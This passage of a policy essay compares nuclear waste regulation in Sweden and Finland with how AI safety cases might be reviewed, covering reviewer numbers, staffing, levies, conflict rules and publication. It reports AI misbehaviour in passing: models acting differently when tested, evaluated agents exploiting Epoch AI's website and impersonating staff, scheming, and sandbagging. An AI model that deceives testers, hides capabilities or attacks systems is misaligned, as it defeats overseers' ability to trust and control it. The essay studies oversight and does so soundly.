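SKB published KBS-3 in 1983 and still uses it, so a reviewer who learned about copper in the 1990s could apply that knowledge in 2018. AI models change much faster. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. But the steps between leaders have become smaller, so a reviewer's knowledge probably stays useful for longer than seven weeks.

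SSM's staff could estimate the radiation dose implied by an argument about copper and compare it with Sweden's risk limit. AI has no agreed limit of this kind. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs put missing risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept.

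Posiva could not bury a canister without STUK's support, so it had to answer STUK's questions however long that took. AI developers can mostly release a model without permission. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but none had become law by November 2026, according to a lawyer's overview (Tam, in *United States*). Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, but a developer could release and withdraw a model between two audits.

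AI developers also recruit the people who might check them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out, one had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to a California state agency. SSM also competed with SKB for staff, but presumably not against salaries as high as those in AI.

Testers can run the actual model a company plans to release as often as they like, and they find out within months how it behaves in use, whereas nobody can test a canister for 100,000 years. Google DeepMind has published the tests behind one of its safety cases so that others can rerun them. Penfold, by contrast, had to rebuild SKB's calculations by trial and error.

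An AI model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so tests of a model can mislead in a way that tests of copper cannot. They can also do damage. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026, agents in an outside firm's evaluation tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

### How many reviewers it would take

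At least one published paper records the work involved in reviewing an AI safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that such harm would require both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and argued from its tests that the model lacked at least one of the two.

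Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read it separately, then two of them checked every step of the argument while others looked for counterexamples. They found that severe harm does not require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers considered DeepMind's tests moderate evidence that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

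They also had to set their own threshold for "severe harm", which DeepMind had not defined. Their threshold included losses above $1 billion from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees.

Four person-months is a low estimate, because the team covered one kind of risk in one round and saw no internal documents. STUK's review of Posiva's construction licence application took about 20 person-years. If an AI review needed as much work, ten full-time reviewers would take two years. At the recent pace, the lead on Epoch's index would change about 15 times in those two years, or about once every seven weeks. To finish within seven weeks, the regulator would need about 150 reviewers (20 × 52 ÷ 7).

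| Work needed | Where the figure comes from | Time for ten reviewers | Reviewers needed to finish in seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 person-months | Barrett and colleagues, one round | Under two weeks | 3 |
| 5 person-years | A quarter of STUK's review | Six months | About 37 |
| 10 person-years | Half of STUK's review | One year | About 75 |
| 20 person-years | STUK's review | Two years | About 150 |
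| 55 person-years | Rough estimate for STUK's operating licence review | Five and a half years | About 410 |

There is no good evidence for choosing between these rows. An AI safety case doesn't have to cover an ice age, but it may have to cover weapons, hacking and loss of control together. Seven weeks is only a benchmark, since no law sets that deadline.

Even with 150 people, a regulator probably could not finish in seven weeks. SSM's copper specialists needed results from its groundwater specialists, and SSM and STUK both spent much of their time waiting for answers from the companies they were reviewing. It would be more realistic to review an AI company's first model thoroughly and then review only what changes in later models. If each later model needed a tenth of the original work, or two person-years, about 15 full-time reviewers, the size of SSM's core group, could review it in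 seven weeks.

The tenth is a guess, and Posiva's change of clay during the operating licence review shows that one change can reopen a lot of finished work. Several developers may also release models in the same seven weeks. But the calculation suggests that an AI regulator should ask for safety cases that clearly show what has changed since the last one.

### Recruiting before the first application

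STUK began to assess its gaps six years before Posiva applied. Heinonen advised other regulators to start early because people need time to learn regulatory work. STUK could plan like this because it knew roughly when the application would come. AI developers have no application to make, but a new law can give a regulator a date to work towards. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (Piper Alderman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Australian Government announced plans for a frontier AI regulator and mandatory independent evaluations, but gave no starting date.

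Under both the Australian plan and the one the British MPs want, a new regulator would enforce the rules and each country's existing AI institute would supply the technical expertise. The IAEA's rule on outside advice suggests that the regulator would also need its own staff who can judge the institute's advice.

Pay is an obvious difficulty for AI regulators. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the EU's AI Office as likely understaffed, unable to offer competitive salaries and bound by the Commission's rigid hiring rules. STUK kept a small group of key experts and bought the rest of the expertise it needed from outside. An AI regulator could do the same if it paid its own small group well.

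Even good staff may fall behind, though. AI regulators rely on "interactional expertise", the ability to talk credibly with developers without building the systems themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this expertise starts to fall short as models advance and regulators' capacity stays about the same. Disclosure does not help if the regulator cannot process what it receives. STUK's task was easier because copper and clay stayed the same while its staff learned.

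AI reviewers do not always have to understand the model. SSM's staff took the critics' assumptions about copper as given and worked out the consequences. AI reviewers could likewise assume that a model is capable and trying to escape, then judge the network blocks, access rights and monitoring around it, which a security specialist can inspect. This would work less well once millions of customers use the model, and it would fail if the model were better at breaking security than the reviewers were at checking it.

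### Following the work as it proceeds

INSITE could follow the site investigations because SKB, knowing that the authorities would later judge its application, let INSITE see the data and meet the scientists. AI regulators have good reason to start equally early. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical industries a safety case begins with a system's development and continues until its decommissioning. The 2026 break-ins also happened during testing, before release.

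AI regulators often don't know what there is to monitor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know how much computing a company used, or what a model can do, to establish that the law covers it, but cannot demand that information until it has done so. New York's law eases this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years.

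Some proposals go further. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Amodei's embedded evaluators would have permanent access to a developer's work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gradual path in which companies first notify the regulator of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each run, and perhaps eventually need approval. According to the paper, sharing the assessment would add little burden for the company. That is plausible, but the regulator would need staff to read it, and STUK spent most of its 250 person-years on work between applications.

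Companies can object that every outsider is a security risk, and the risk is real. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. It suggests reading rooms, a log of every file a reviewer opens, and access limited to what each reviewer's task requires. Reviewers may also find security holes that the company has missed.

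INSITE's experience points to a second risk, that the advisers become too close to the company. INSITE could stop its informal meetings before SKB applied. An AI regulator would have no similar point at which to stop meeting a developer that releases a model every few months, so it would have to rotate its evaluators instead.

### Rehearsing on a draft

STUK's rehearsal in 2010 worked because Posiva had to submit a serious draft and knew that STUK would later judge the final version. AI regulators could practise now on real documents, such as DeepMind's case or Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Any of the three public bodies could spare the four person-months that Barrett's team needed.

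When reviewers practise on a published case, nobody has to answer their questions. DeepMind's only involvement was to clarify its main claim for Barrett and colleagues beforehand and comment on a draft of their paper. The reviewers wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing parts, as STUK did with some of Posiva's documents in 2013. A regulator would therefore learn more if one developer agreed to submit a draft safety case and answer questions for a few months.

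Staff time could be a problem. The EU is setting up "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that similar schemes in finance were extremely resource-intensive, and that a sandbox may lose trust if its staff don't understand the technology. But reviewing one document takes far less staff time than supervising a product, and staff can make their beginners' mistakes before a real decision depends on their work. SKI learned a great deal from an imaginary repository, so the rehearsal would still be useful even if the model were out of date by the end.

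### Outsiders under conflict rules

SSM could bar experts with links to SKB because enough specialists in copper, clay and rock had worked elsewhere, many of them abroad. AI regulators have fewer independent specialists to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends audits by independent third parties, but notes that the pool of technical experts is small and that many of them hold equity in the companies they would audit.

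The scope of the outside review also matters. Homewood and colleagues discuss having accounting firms, law firms or specialist AI evaluators review whether a company follows its own safety framework. In their most thorough version, a Big Four accounting firm and subject experts do this every 12 months. An accountant can establish that a company ran the tests it promised. Their paper leaves aside whether those tests were good enough, which is the kind of question that took SSM seven years to answer.

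Strict conflict-of-interest rules might leave a regulator with hardly anyone who understands the newest models. The nuclear regulators found two ways around this. STUK used VTT but kept it out of the detailed review of VTT's own safety assessment, and SSM published Szakálos's criticism under his name. An AI regulator could likewise bar a company's employees and equity holders from judging its safety case, but let them submit signed criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly accepts exceptions to the best practices on independence if the auditor justifies and prominently discloses them.

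The same approach would suit Elon Musk's suggestion, also reported by Fladgate, that competing developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skills and a strong incentive to find faults, so their findings would be useful, but they should have no say in the final decision.

An AI regulator would also have to sign contracts and check for conflicts of interest well before it needs anyone, because a single round of the tendering process SSM had to follow could easily take more than seven weeks.

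### Independent modelling

The nearest AI equivalent of independent modelling is for regulators to run their own tests on the model, which is easier in some ways if the developer grants access. But repeating the developer's tests has the same weakness as STUK's reruns of Posiva's cases, which could not show whether Posiva had chosen the right cases. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out independently how a model could cause severe harm and then compare their list with the developer's.

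They also doubt how much tests can prove, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly on them (AI researchers call this sandbagging). They argue from experience in other safety-critical industries that tests of a system whose inner workings nobody understands cannot, on their own, justify such a high-stakes decision.

That is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but independent testing is still useful. Pensado and Mohanty's model could not show that a canister would last, but it exposed gaps in SKB's documentation and helped SSM decide where to look next. An AI regulator could likewise use its tests to find which assumptions a company's safety argument depends on, and then try to disprove them.

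Tests should also be only part of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues want assurance about the company's processes and organisation as well as its model, and point out that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require both. STUK's enhanced supervision of Posiva was a check on processes and organisation.

### A levy on the industry

Finland can calculate its research levy easily because each nuclear company has an assessed liability for its waste. Nobody has assessed a comparable liability for AI developers, but a government could base a levy on something it can measure, such as spending on computing. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At Finland's rate of 0.08 per cent, Anthropic alone would pay about $32 million a year, over three times CAISSI's 2026 budget.

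This is only an illustration of scale, and a British or European levy would probably have to be based on domestic sales, because the developers spend most of their money elsewhere. Companies might also expect some influence in return. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the expertise firms offer regulators is mixed with self-interest. A levy carries less of that risk than voluntary gifts, such as the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic are giving to the British laboratory, because a company cannot withhold it from a regulator it dislikes.

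It is less clear what a levy would buy. Some of the people trained by Finland's programme went to work for the power companies, and AI developers would probably hire a larger share of the people trained by a similar programme because AI salaries are high. Some of the money should therefore fund long-term posts at universities and public institutes, from which a regulator can hire reviewers when it needs them.

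### Publishing the experts' reports

SSM could publish its outside experts' reports fairly easily because SKB had no competitors and a report on copper corrosion doesn't help anyone cause harm. AI regulators would probably find this harder, because a report on how testers got around a model's safeguards might help people misuse the model and could also reveal trade secrets.

Barrett and colleagues propose that developers say when restricted evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Homewood and colleagues suggest a public summary, with detailed results for key stakeholders. The Swedish experience supports publishing more than a summary, because a summary could easily have hidden how far Scully and Hicks disagreed with Szakálos and Leygraf. It also supports publishing on the day of the decision, which SSM did not do in 2019.

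Barrett's team worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. The concern is fair while sharing is voluntary, but there is some evidence against it. METR publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, and still published a review of another one in March 2026. A law requiring developers to submit safety cases would largely remove the problem, since SKB could not withdraw from review when SSM's experts criticised it.
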